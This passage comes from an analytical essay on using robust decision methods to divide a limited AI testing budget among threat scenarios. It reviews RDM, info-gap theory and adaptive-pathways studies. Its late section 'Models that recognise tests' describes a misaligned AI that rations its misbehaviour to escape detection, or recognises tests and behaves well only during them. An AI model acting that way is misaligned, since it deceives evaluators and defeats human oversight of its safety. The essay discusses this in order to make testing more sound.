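Touzet and colleagues define estimation broadly, to include qualitative ratings and rough bands, such as those in the British government's National Risk Register, which plots threats by approximate likelihood and impact. The judgement that the severe future is likelier than 2.7% is an estimate in this sense. Demanding precise probabilities would be too strong, because the choice between the A-heavy and even plans is a real trade-off that the team can make with that judgement alone. Decision scaling also ends with estimates of likelihood, so its main disagreement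 with conventional risk modelling is about when to make them and how precise they need to be.

Touzet and colleagues are also right that a list of scenarios is not enough. The break-even probability of 2.7% depends on estimates of loss, so if those are wrong, it is wrong too. A team that will estimate neither severity nor likelihood cannot calculate it. Of the comparisons above, only the one between the failure boundaries of the A-heavy and even plans needed no likelihoods, and on that measure there was no trade-off because one plan was never worse than the other.

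With the earlier figures for harm, the pathogen scenario ranks above the ransom scenario if its probability is above 1 in 20,000 a year. The two experts' estimates, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, fall on opposite sides of this break-even probability, so the team needs better evidence or another way to choose. If the pathogen's damage were $1 trillion instead of $100 billion, the break-even probability would fall to 1 in 200,000 and both experts would rank the pathogen first. A better estimate of severity can therefore sometimes settle the ranking even when experts still disagree about likelihood.

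Some decisions also require knowing the level of risk itself. Touzet and colleagues describe a system in which regulators compare a developer's risk estimate with a limit that society has set in advance. Knowing that one testing plan is better than another does not show whether a model's risk is below that limit. A break-even probability is most useful for the narrower task of choosing among a few plans when people broadly agree on the losses and all the credible estimates fall on the same side of it.

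Touzet and colleagues add that numbers help direct further research, because analysts can see which uncertainties matter most. Break-even probabilities can do this too, with less work. A study that might move an expert's estimate across 56% could be worth paying for, but the team has no reason to fund one that might only move it from 40% to 20%, since the plan would stay the same.

### What could replace climate projections in AI

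Climate projections are uncertain, but they come from physics-based models that scientists can test against the climate of the twentieth century. Brown and colleagues use projections only for the variables and scales on which the models have performed reasonably well. AI testers have no comparable models and would have to combine expert judgement, uplift studies and records of past incidents, all of which provide much weaker evidence about the future.

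Expert judgement is the most widely available. Touzet and colleagues consider it essential for new risks, but warn that it is prone to bias and hard to check against outside evidence. They recommend structured methods, such as training experts to give well-calibrated probabilities and letting them revise their answers after seeing the group's anonymous reasoning. In one study they describe, Malcolm Murray showed cybersecurity specialists increasingly difficult tasks that a language model could solve. The specialists then estimated how likely attackers with such a model would be to complete a particular step of an attack. This connects test results to a real danger, but only through the specialists' opinions. Experts who have read the same papers may share mistakes, like climate models that share code, so ten similar answers may provide little more evidence than one.

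Uplift studies compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model's help. Of the three, they are the closest to an experiment because they supply measurements. A study of amateurs doing laboratory work could narrow the range for b, but it would not show how many people would attempt an attack or whether they would obtain the materials. Its results would also apply only to the models tested.

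Incident records include attackers' real behaviour, but Touzet and colleagues point out that historical data on AI risks are lacking. For some threats, even the rate of attacks without AI is poorly known. Attackers also learn from their failures, so a hundred failed attempts do not show that the next one will fail. The records are probably more useful for the ransom scenario than for the amateur's pathogen, because ransom attacks already happen.

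Unlike water planners, who cannot sample the climate of 2075, the testing team can get a rough measure of h from its trial week on B. A value below about 2.1 would let the team rule out failure of the even plan for any b up to 80 without forecasting attackers' behaviour.

With evidence this weak, the even plan in the two-future comparison is easier to defend than the A-heavy plan. The team only has to argue that the severe future has more than a 2.7% chance to justify the even plan, but it has to be more than 97% sure that the severe future won't happen to justify the A-heavy one. Forecasts of AI progress were out of date within months in 2026, so they don't justify that much confidence.

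## What comparisons and experiments show about these methods

RDM, info-gap theory and decision scaling can each give the ten-week team a reason to prefer its even plan, but that isn't evidence that the plan will turn out well. A real team would want to know whether people who use these methods make better decisions than people who don't. Researchers have applied two methods to the same problem, run experiments on people making choices, and reviewed how planners use the methods in practice.

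### RDM and info-gap theory

In 2012 Jim Hall, Robert Lempert and colleagues published a comparison of robust decision making and info-gap theory on climate policy. They compared four strategies for greenhouse gas emissions under varying assumptions about several factors, including a possible abrupt response once the climate passed some threshold. They also allowed for people learning about the threshold over time. A draft of the study, which Sniedovich discusses in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, used 2,662 futures and a modified version of DICE, a model that links the economy to the climate.

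Robust decision making (RDM) and info-gap theory led to similar but not identical recommendations. They differed in the order of the analysis and in how they handled imprecise probabilities and gains. Info-gap theory scores the chance of a windfall separately, as opportuneness, whereas an RDM analyst who uses regret counts a missed gain as a kind of loss.

The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both methods used the same model and the same four options, so an error in the model would have affected both. The agreement may also depend on the starting estimate. In the ten-week example, info-gap theory favours the even plan from some estimates and the B-heavy plan from others, so a comparison that starts from only one estimate could find either agreement or disagreement with RDM. Sniedovich argues that the climate study had so few futures (2,662) that the analysts could have checked them all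 instead of searching outwards from an estimate.

*Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support* (Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker, 2016) reports that Matrosov and colleagues reached much the same conclusion when they compared RDM with info-gap theory on London's water supply in 2013. In another study that year, Matrosov and colleagues used RDM and the water industry's economic optimisation method to choose packages of measures for raising water supply and managing demand, and the two methods gave quite different results. For a water company, giving up conventional optimisation may therefore change the plan more than choosing between RDM and info-gap theory.

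Other comparisons found larger differences between methods. Roach and colleagues compared info-gap theory with robust optimisation, which uses an algorithm to search for plans whose results do not depend too heavily on any one future. The two methods produced substantially different plans.

### RDM and adaptive pathways on one river

Kwakkel and colleagues compared RDM with dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a method that maps sequences of actions and their tipping points. They applied both to the Waas, an imaginary river based on a stretch of the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. The 20 options included higher dikes, side channels that give the river more room, floating houses and earlier evacuation. The uncertain factors were climate change, land use, the strength of the dikes, the damage a given flood would do and how far cooperation with countries upstream would reduce the river's flow.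 They measured deaths, flood damage and costs over 100 years.

The RDM analysts first ran 5,000 futures with no new policy. Damage exceeded €50 billion in 972 of them, and scenario discovery traced most of these to severe climate change combined with urban growth, with 91% coverage and 90% density. The analysts then tested five options, kept the two most promising, dikes and giving the river more room, and looked for the remaining failures. After that they tried to improve only the dikes, so giving the river more room remained only as an addition to them.

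In the pathways analysis, an algorithm searched for good sequences of up to three actions.

| | RDM | Adaptive pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Plans examined | 14 | 1,000 |
| Model runs | 70,000 | 200,000 |
| Measure of success | Damage or deaths below a threshold | Average and spread of deaths, damage and costs |
| Cue for the next action | Many days of low flow, averaged over 30 years | A sufficiently harmful flood in the past five years |
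| Result | One adaptive plan | 11 pathways |

Raising the dikes to withstand a 1-in-1,000 flood was the only solution that appeared in both analyses. Both methods also produced plans that raise the dikes in stages, but the plans differ in what triggers each stage. The RDM plan uses a signpost that earlier research on the Rhine had identified as one of the best indicators of climate change, so planners can act before a disaster, whereas in the pathways they wait for a harmful event.

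The RDM plan did well on the measures used for the pathways. None of the 11 pathways beat it on every measure, although the algorithm had examined about 70 times as many plans as the RDM analysis. The analysts' experience may partly explain this, since they had worked on the Waas before and knew which signpost to try. Unlike the RDM analysis, the pathways analysis also produced a map of which later actions each first step leaves open. For example, raising the dikes first would be enough for 50 to 75 years, while a small or medium-sized side-channel scheme would be enough for only a few years.

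Kwakkel and colleagues acknowledge that RDM leaves many choices to the analyst. For example, they lowered the damage threshold from €50 billion to €10 billion after the first round, because starting with the stricter limit would have given PRIM too many failures and produced many overlapping boxes. In a real case, they say, the people affected would define success at the outset. PRIM's explanations of the failures also got worse as the plans improved. In the second round, two boxes together covered 64% of the failures. In the third, one box covered 41%, and 54% of the cases in that box were failures. A team that keeps improving its plan may likewise find that the remaining failures have no simple description.

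They conclude that the methods complement each other, and suggest using scenario discovery to find signposts and an optimiser to arrange the actions. All three researchers had helped to develop adaptive pathways, and Lempert had helped to develop RDM before co-writing the climate comparison, so neither comparison was independent of the methods' developers.

### Experiments on people who have to choose

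People may not choose a robust plan even when a method identifies one. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several objectives and a very uncertain future. Everyone used a computer tool that encouraged them to explore a large and varied set of options. One group saw the uncertainty presented as scenarios and the other as forecasts. The scenario group chose robust strategies, meaning ones that performed well over the full range of uncertainties, significantly more often.

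The difference seems to have arisen largely because people who saw scenarios paid more attention to the worst futures. This was not quite the reason the researchers had expected. Columbia University, where the project was based, had said beforehand that scenarios might help people restructure a decision by designing additional, adaptive options, but both groups in the experiment explored the options in similar ways.

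That could be an improvement or a new bias. If people usually neglect bad outcomes, scenarios may correct the neglect, but they may also lead people to give too much weight to a single extreme future. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because it counted a preference for robustness as success. According to Columbia University's *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, the researchers planned to record how often people identified the successful adaptive strategy, or made the "right" decision. But someone with a trustworthy forecast could reasonably choose a less robust strategy that does better in the likely futures.

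*Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments on how people respond to the results of scenario discovery. Analysts can make these results more accurate and simpler by tilting the box, so that one condition limits a combination of several factors. Users preferred this greater accuracy and simplicity mainly when the combined factors were similar in kind. An AI testing team could probably add the weeks needed to write tasks to the weeks needed to find specialists, and call the total a delay. It would have more trouble explaining a weighted sum of attackers' skill and the price of laboratory equipment.

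Parker and colleagues also interviewed experts about scenarios from both sources. The experts found scenarios developed by qualitative methods easier to understand and most useful for deciding what an analysis should include. They thought the computer-derived scenarios contained more relevant information and were more useful for understanding trade-offs and choosing between them. The interviews did not measure whether the scenarios helped anyone make better choices.

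The psychologist Nicola Clayton (2026) observes in *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios* that bank supervisors and other institutions now rely heavily on climate scenarios, but that formally modelled futures often fail to guide action. She attributes this partly to how people imagine the future. On her account, a future affects decisions when people can picture it, follow it as a story and discuss it with others, and when their institution treats it as legitimate. She proposes that a scenario's form influences how easily people can construct, compare and mentally rehearse possible futures.

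Her article proposes a framework without testing it, but the framework fits what Parker's experts said and the Sacramento reviewers' call for a crisp message. A testing team could describe one future from a failure region as a story, alongside the conditions that define the region. Clayton warns that narrative can mislead judgement as well as improve it. For example, a vivid account of the amateur's pathogen might make the scenario seem more likely without adding evidence.

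### What reviews of practice found

Planners have tried these methods many times, but mostly as demonstrations. *Decision making under deep uncertainties* (Bonjean Stanton and Roelich, 2021) reviewed 37 infrastructure case studies published between 2010 and early 2020. Twenty-eight were about water, 19 used RDM and only one used info-gap theory. About 80% showed how a method could be applied or explored it as research. The rest were carried out in practice or done for a particular decision-maker, like RAND's work for the Inland Empire agency.

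The methods require so much skill and so many resources that decision-makers rarely use them themselves, and analysts have mostly applied them on their behalf. Bonjean Stanton and Roelich cite earlier advice against using them when the budget for a decision is tight. In the ten-week example, the time the analysis takes could soon outweigh its benefit. Suppose the team would otherwise have chosen the A-heavy plan, which fails in 7 of the 16 futures. Instead, it spends part of the ten weeks on the analysis and splits the rest evenly. If the analysis takes one week, the even split fails in 5 futures, and if it takes two or three, in 6. If it takes four, the even split fails in 8, and the team would have done better without the analysis.

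None of the 37 case studies considered how an organisation's objectives and culture restrict its options, so some of the recommended plans may never have been feasible. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* describes a similar problem in scenario planning generally, where even well-made scenarios can fail to affect policy if the information is irrelevant, the right people don't support the work or the work doesn't fit the organisation's routines.

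Lempert hopes that these methods can repair the "fractured conversations" among experts, decision-makers and the public by having people work out solutions together. But only 15 of the 43 documents in the review describe the people affected as helping to shape the analysis, for instance by defining the problem or choosing the measures. The other 28 mention them only in passing or describe consulting them for information. The documents therefore offer little support for Lempert's hope, though Bonjean Stanton and Roelich acknowledge that documents written for journals may leave out much of what happened.

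Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, still describe practical uptake of such methods as limited, and attribute this partly to the lack of a single catalogue of tools. They compiled one with 16 tools and 28 guides, games and other resources. None of the tools requires advanced programming, but only five of the resources give in-depth technical guidance. Large problems also remain difficult. A plan with 12 settings and ten possible values for each has a trillion versions, so analysts have to rely on search algorithms. Better software would help with large problems, but it would not make a finished analysis fit the way an organisation makes decisions.

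Climate policy follows the same pattern. *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition* (2025) notes that modellers often analyse uncertainty but rarely use the analysis to design robust policies, and that they mostly vary a model's inputs rather than its structure. *A robust decision-making approach in climate policy design* applies RDM to Britain's Sixth Carbon Budget, a legal limit on the country's emissions, mainly to show how fragile the conventional modelling behind such policies is. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses RDM to compare policies across several climate-economy models with different structures, without giving each structure a probability, and finds that seeking robustness to the choice of model favours faster emissions cuts. This is a substantive result about policy, but it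 doesn't show that any government has changed course.

NESO, which operates Great Britain's electricity system, has regularly used a robustness measure called "Least Worst Regret" to make large investment decisions about the network. The rule minimises the largest regret without using probabilities. However, a project to prepare NESO for its new role in planning the network concluded that the rule may not be fit for purpose. The project proposed robust Bayesian analysis instead, which tests a decision against a range of probabilities.

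### Whether the chosen plans did better

None of these comparisons, experiments and reviews followed a chosen plan long enough to learn whether it did better than the plan people would otherwise have picked. Kwakkel and colleagues explicitly limited their comparison to the written plans and how they were drafted, excluding how plans perform when carried out. Bonjean Stanton and Roelich did not trace whether the demonstrations they reviewed influenced later decisions. The case for the methods therefore rests on their logic and on simulations, with no track record to test it.

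Such a record would be hard to build because a robust plan is meant to do acceptably in many futures, but only one of them happens. In 13 of the ten-week team's 16 futures, the even and A-heavy plans either both pass or both fail, so the outcome wouldn't distinguish them. Researchers would have to follow many decisions, some made with these methods and some without, and the results of infrastructure plans can take decades to appear.

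A more practical test would use the rules for releasing water from Lake Superior, which changed in 2015. Analysts can run the old rules on the water supplies recorded since then and compare the results with what happened under the new rules. But this would test only one plan in one stretch of weather, and it would show little about how robust the new rules are if no extreme conditions had occurred.

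## Using the methods to allocate AI testing effort, and where they break down

AI testing teams have very few case studies to consult, while water planners can draw on dozens before they stress-test a plan. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists robust decision making (RDM) among the techniques a developer could use to choose between releasing a model, delaying it and adding safeguards. It describes the suitability of these techniques for frontier AI as "largely untested" and highly dependent on context. It also describes cost-benefit analysis, a more familiar technique, as poorly suited to these decisions, because uncertainty is high and nobody can quantify some of the harms.

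### What people have tried

At least one full computational study concerns AI, though not AI testing. In *Managing AI's Economic Future*, written for RAND, Sytsma (2025) modelled the economy and ran 81 packages of automation policies through thousands of futures. The futures differed in how fast automation spreads, how much it raises productivity and how far tasks in production complement one another. Whatever the objective, all the best packages strongly encouraged firms to improve processes they had already automated. RDM can therefore answer a question about AI clearly when analysts have a workable model. RAND's summary describes robustness as the probability of achieving the desired outcomes, a definition that assumes the futures are equally likely.

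Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, come closer to the problem of dividing limited effort among threats. They ask what a government would need to be able to do in an AI crisis, such as contain a model that people are already using. They cover four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attack and cyberattack. For each class, they pick three yes-or-no questions and look for scenarios that fit each of the eight combinations of answers. For biological threats, they ask whether anyone intends the outcome, whether the person using the AI is authorised to use it, and whether few or many people have access.

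Team members judged by hand, without running a simulation, whether each capability would help in each scenario, whether a government could have it ready in time, whether anything could replace it, and what side effects it would have. They rated 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each, and then applied several decision rules to the ratings. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. The exception was a rule that counted only decisive capabilities, under which mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing deployed models in 32%.

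Mengesha and colleagues treat this ranking as tentative, as they should with so few ratings. If a larger exercise found the same pattern, a government could start work before deciding how cautious to be. A testing team could copy the format in a few days, with possible tests as rows and threat scenarios as columns. However, it would also be assuming probabilities without stating them. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that when nobody weights the scenarios, the types that appear most often on the list get the most weight. In their example, 12 of 15 American national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, so the resulting list of capabilities leaned towards terrorism too.

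RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) also argues for robustness without computing it. It recommends investments that are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or by an unexpected technical route. For governments, these include technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track trends and forums for international coordination. But the report concedes that many of these preparations may not mature in time if the shortest credible forecasts are right. The investments therefore fail in scenarios where they take longer to build than the time available, and a stress test would have made this failure region one of its main results.

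The same reasoning applies to a testing team that wants to build shared tools for every threat scenario. If the ten-week team spends two weeks on the tools, it breaks even only if testing goes 25% faster in the other eight. If testing goes 50% faster, an even split fails in 3 of the 16 futures instead of 4. If building the tools takes all ten weeks, the team tests nothing.

Written scenarios can also expose a failure condition. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes drafting a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development. While writing it, the forecasters realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify compliance, much of which did not exist, so they added a crash programme to develop it. Writing one story was enough to identify the missing technology, but not to determine how late it could arrive before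 the agreement failed.

*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) directly addresses how to divide a testing budget, though for a narrower problem. Benchmarks for AI agents usually give every test scenario the same number of trials. An adaptive method instead moves trials towards scenarios where serious failures seem likely. With 6% of the full trial budget, it found 86% of what a perfectly informed tester could have found. Spreading the same trials evenly found less than a third as much. This is good evidence for adjusting a plan as results come in. But the test scenarios already existed, and running another trial takes little effort. A team choosing between the hospital ransom and the amateur's pathogen still has to decide which tests to write.

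### A procedure for a testing team

None of these projects runs testing plans through a model of AI threats, but a team could build such a model from existing parts. It could start with a quantitative risk model like those that Murray and colleagues build by sorting attacks by actor, target and vector. Ziosi and colleagues mention nine such models for cyberattacks. They also describe work by Rodriguez and colleagues, who look for the bottlenecks in an attack and estimate how much AI reduces their cost. The procedure below is a proposal that nobody has tried on a real testing budget.

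| Step | What the team produces | How a reviewer checks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Replace probabilities with ranges | A list of uncertain factors, each with a range and the evidence for both ends | Look for a credible estimate outside the range |
| 2. Link testing to harm | A formula for how much harm each week of testing prevents, and at least one rival formula | Swap the formulas and see whether the plans change places |
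| 3. Run the plans | The code, and every plan's loss in every future | Recalculate a few losses by hand and rerun the code on new futures |
| 4. Find the failure regions | Two or three conditions for each plan, with density and coverage, at several failure thresholds | Search for failures outside the regions |
| 5. Choose the first tests | A list of tests, with the result that would change the plan | Strike out any test whose result would change nothing |
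| 6. Set signposts | For each sign, the reading that prompts a review and the person responsible | Compare how fast the sign has moved with how long a response takes |

First, the team sets aside the experts' probability distributions and keeps only the lowest and highest values that any expert would defend. It should save the distributions because it may want them later to judge how likely a failure region is. It also has to keep known links between factors. For example, if a more capable model helps attackers at three stages of an attack, the success rates at those stages should rise together. Otherwise, many of the futures will be implausible.

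How the computer samples a range matters as much as where the range begins and ends. The two experts put the annual chance of the pathogen scenario at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If the computer draws values evenly between those figures, about 91% of the futures will have a chance above 1 in 10,000. If it gives each factor of ten equal weight, only half will. The share of futures in which a plan fails could therefore differ greatly between the two samples, although both cover the same range. The team should run both and rely only on results that hold in each.

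The second step is the hardest, because existing risk models estimate the harm from an attack but contain no term for testing. A week of testing prevents harm only if the test finds the danger, managers respond and the response works. The team has to estimate all three and should write them as separate factors so that a reviewer can challenge each one.

The third and fourth steps use the ordinary tools of exploratory modeling and scenario discovery. The team should include the plan it would have chosen anyway, since the exercise is worth doing only if it might change that plan.

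### Choosing what to test first

Once the team has the failure regions, it can look for tests that would show whether the world is inside one. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by RAND's forecasting group and the forecasting platform Metaculus, uses a related filter that favours drivers of change that are both important and uncertain. A testing team needs a stricter filter. It should test a factor early if the factor helps determine whether the plan fails, credible estimates fall on both sides of the region's edge, and a test could show which side the true value is on.

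In the pathogen scenario, whether a plan fails may well depend on how many people would attempt an attack, which no laboratory study can measure. A study could show whether a model helps amateurs complete a difficult step that now stops most of them. If failure requires both many attempts and this help, a clear finding that the model doesn't help could mean the team no longer needs to know how many people would try. Work on the pathogen would then start with that step rather than with a broad test of biological knowledge.

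This rule could draw a team towards whatever is easy to measure, so the team should also list the factors that determine failure but that it cannot test, and give the list to people who can act on them. For example, an intelligence agency may know more about attackers' intentions, and a company can add a safeguard without knowing how many attackers there are.

The team also needs to be able to act on the answer. In the ten-week example, suppose the team knew exactly b, the harm from B if the team misses it, and h, the number of weeks of testing needed to halve that harm. If the team could only divide its ten weeks differently, this knowledge would not reduce the number of failures, because the even plan already passes in all 12 futures where any split would. A trial week on B is useful because managers might respond to the result by releasing the six-week reserve, delaying the model or adding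 a safeguard. The team should get them to agree on the response before it runs the test, when nobody yet knows whose project the result will delay.

### No validated link between testing and harm

The most serious objection to the procedure is that its second step may rely on a guess about how testing reduces harm, which would make every loss calculated from that formula a guess too. Ziosi and colleagues point out that evaluations measure what a model can do, which isn't enough on its own to estimate risk. They find little guidance on how to feed test results into a broader risk model.

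The best reply is that a choice between plans can stay the same despite errors that would make a forecast useless. The ten-week formula assumes that a company prevents all the harm its testers uncover. The table shows how many of the 16 futures each plan fails in if the company prevents only a fixed share of that harm.

| Share of uncovered harm that the company prevents | A-heavy | Even | B-heavy |
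|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| 80% | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| 50% | 15 | 15 | 16 |

At 80%, the even plan fails twice as often as before, but still only in futures where both other plans fail too. There is still good reason to choose it, but the earlier estimate of how well it works no longer holds. At 50%, the split hardly matters, because almost everything fails. A team in that position should stop arguing about how to split the weeks and find out why the company responds so weakly to what its testers find.

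This reply is limited because the team has changed only one part of the formula, and a different change might reverse the order, as the two-week delay in starting on B did in one future. A result that holds under four rival formulas is more convincing than one that holds under two, but nobody can say how many are enough. The team can reasonably use the procedure to compare plans, but should not publish the losses as estimates of harm.

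### Attackers who adapt

Unlike rivers, attackers change their methods when a company blocks them. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites work by Lukošiūtė and Swanda showing that even sophisticated evaluations miss real risks when attackers adapt or conditions change quickly.

If attackers adapt, a different plan can do best. Suppose A and B are two kinds of cyberattack, and criminals who cannot carry out A turn to B instead. Each unit of harm that testing prevents in A then adds one unit to b, which testing of B can still reduce. The A-heavy plan now fails in 12 of the 16 futures, the even plan in 8 and the B-heavy plan in 6. The even plan loses its lead because part of the harm it prevents in A now occurs through B.

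The team can handle this by adding the attackers' response to the model and running each plan with and without it. If the ranking stays the same, the team can ignore the response. If the ranking changes, as it does here, the choice depends on whether the two scenarios share attackers, which specialists can often answer. Ransom gangs could easily switch from hospitals to schools, but few would learn the microbiology needed for a biological attack. The model will still leave out any response that nobody has imagined.

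### Threats that nobody listed

If a model leaves out a threat, it can't show that a plan would fail against it. A familiar threat can also be listed in the wrong form. Mengesha and colleagues note that pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations did not anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread.

Their grid of yes-or-no questions is a partial remedy. A team that lists biological threats by thinking about attackers will include terrorists and lone amateurs, but it might never write down a qualified researcher who follows a model's bad advice and causes an accident. One cell of the grid covers such cases, where someone authorised to use the system causes harm that nobody intended. The questions still have to be chosen, and Mengesha and colleagues accept that another team would draw a different grid.

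The team can also keep some time for open-ended probing, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour without a particular scenario in mind. If it reserves one of its ten weeks and splits the rest evenly, it fails in 5 of the 16 futures instead of 4. The team can't use the model to estimate the value of what testers might find in that week, so managers have to decide whether the probing justifies failing in one more future.

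Low-priority scenarios need careful labels. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* points out that a scenario with few trials and no failures is unexamined, not proven safe. If the ten-week team chose the A-heavy plan, its report should state beside the result for B that B received only two weeks of testing, so that readers don't assume the brief test showed it to be safe.

### When every plan fails

In four of the 16 futures, B is both severe and hard to test, and no division of ten weeks keeps the loss below 20. Every plan fails in those four futures, so counting failures cannot rank the plans there, even though those futures matter most.

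In the harshest future, the B-heavy plan loses about four units less than the even plan, so a manager who expects things to go badly might prefer it. But when every plan's loss is far above the limit, a four-unit difference is a poor basis for a decision, particularly since the formula is a guess.

The plans share this failure mainly because the budget is too small. With 24 weeks, the team could spend 5 on A and 19 on B and pass in all 16 futures, including the harshest. Managers who will not approve 24 weeks then know which futures they are leaving uncovered. They can respond by restricting who may use the model, delaying its release or preparing for an attack. Mengesha thinks developers' safety policies neglect preparation because they are based on the assumption that prevention will work. He proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would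 file plans for responding to a common set of scenarios.

In a real model, all the options could fail together in a much larger share of futures than in this one, perhaps in most of them. The team should then describe the conditions for success rather than those for failure, as the Sacramento analysts did.

### Signposts that come too late

A testing plan soon becomes outdated, so the sixth step is to decide what should prompt a review. Sarma and colleagues suggest indicators of AI progress that a team could adapt. The first three signs below draw on their work, and the fourth comes from the ten-week example.

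| Sign | What a change could mean for the testing plan |
|---|---|
| An AI system completes software projects that take several weeks, without help | Scenarios that assumed a skilled human attacker may need new tests |
| AI does more than half of the work of AI research | The ranges for next year's capabilities are probably too narrow |
| A model does much better on tests of dangerous skills in biology or hacking | A factor may have crossed the edge of a failure region |
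| The team's own tests find problems more slowly than expected | h may be high, so the team may need its reserve |

Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI systems have passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks that their designers expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They explain that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their significance when a system reaches them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. But they also want decision-makers to set explicit triggers for reassessment, and the first two signs in the table come from their examples. The two positions are compatible if people must review the plan when a system crosses a threshold but remain free to decide what to do.

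A review that nobody has to act on is also easy to ignore. A team can keep reviews but automate the steps that take little effort and can be reversed, leaving those that take more effort to judgement. For example, a high reading for h could immediately release two weeks of the reserve and trigger a managers' meeting within days to decide on the other four weeks.

Even a good sign is useless unless it appears early enough for people to notice it, agree on what it means and act before the harm occurs. Sarma and colleagues note that models can saturate a benchmark within months of its release, and they consider annual assessments too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. A team would do better to check its signposts whenever a developer trains a more capable model, rather than on a fixed schedule.

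Sarma and colleagues argue that a model able to help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone can buy it. Detecting the capability that early requires access before release. A company's own testers can watch for it, but outside evaluators may learn of it months later, so some of their signposts will be out of date.

Signposts also need upkeep. Mengesha notes that false alarms damage a system's credibility and create pressure to relax its standards, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed. Without steady funding, live indicators turn into occasional check-ins that give no early warning. Readings can also go out of date quickly, even within the RAND report. One chapter records a score of about 85% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark in February 2026, but the table of indicators in the next chapter still places frontier models well below experts on it.

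### Models that recognise tests

All the calculations so far assume that more testing reveals more. That may be false if a model can detect tests and behaves better during them.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) examines the favourable case first, in which a misaligned AI cannot tell tests from real use. The AI gains 1 each time it misbehaves after release and a smaller amount, u, each time it complies. If testers catch it misbehaving even once, they do not release it, and it gains nothing. It therefore chooses the rate of misbehaviour, p, that gives it the best balance between gains after release and the risk of being caught. With N tests, that rate is:

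p = 1 − [1 ÷ (1 − u)] × [N ÷ (N + 1)]

If compliance is worth nothing to the AI and there are 1,000 tests, it misbehaves about once in 1,001 cases, and the tests have a 63% chance of catching it. If it passes them all, it behaves well more than 99.9% of the time. Running 10,000 tests would cut its rate of misbehaviour to roughly a tenth but leave the chance of catching it at about 63%, so in this model extra testing helps mainly by making the AI more careful.

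All of this depends on the AI being unable to spot a test. If it can, it could comply in every test and misbehave afterwards, however many tests are run. Models sometimes state in their output that a task may be a test, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that increasingly capable systems might make assessments less accurate, particularly when they act as agents. Suspecting a test does not necessarily change a model's behaviour, but testers cannot assume that a model has not noticed it is being tested.

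For the ten-week team, a model that hides B in every test is like an infinite h. Weeks spent on B then prevent nothing, so the A-heavy plan has the lowest loss of the three in every future. Following the procedure would lead the team to neglect the danger that the model conceals best. The trial week would mislead the team too, because finding nothing could mean that B is harmless, that testing it is slow, or that the model is hiding it.

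The team can add a factor for whether the model behaves in tests as it does in real use, and try to settle it before dividing the weeks. Testers could compare the model's behaviour in obvious tests with its behaviour in tasks that closely resemble real work. If the behaviour differs, ordinary tests of B should wait until the team has better ones, and the company should rely more on monitoring and restrictions after release. If it does not differ, the team can be more confident in the tests but not certain, because the model may have recognised both the obvious tests and the realistic tasks as tests.

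The difficulty is greatest for scenarios about a model's own conduct, such as loss of control. In the ransom scenario, testers mostly want to know whether a model can do a task when asked. A model could hide that ability too, but testers can compare its answers with the work of attackers who already use similar models.

### Which uses survive

The methods are safest for comparing a short list of plans, provided that one plan fails only in futures where the others also fail, and that this holds under several formulas for the effect of testing. The team can then choose that plan without agreeing on probabilities or having a trustworthy estimate of harm. If the plans fail in different futures, the methods can still narrow the disagreement to a break-even probability or a single question, such as whether two kinds of attack share attackers.

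The methods also remain useful for choosing the order of tests in scenarios about human misuse, where a capability test can answer an important question. They are much less reliable for ordering tests in scenarios about a model's own conduct, until testers have reason to think that the model behaves the same way when it suspects it is being tested. A finding that every plan fails can support a request for more time or stronger safeguards, even if nobody trusts the exact loss estimates.

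Because of these obstacles, the results cannot be used to certify that a model is safe, to estimate total risk or to dismiss a threat that received little testing. A company that wants to know whether the remaining uses justify the effort could try the procedure on a decision it made a year ago, using only what it knew then. It could check whether later events stayed within the ranges, and whether the tests the procedure put first would have changed the plan. AI has moved fast enough that the company would not have to wait decades for the answer, as a water agency might.
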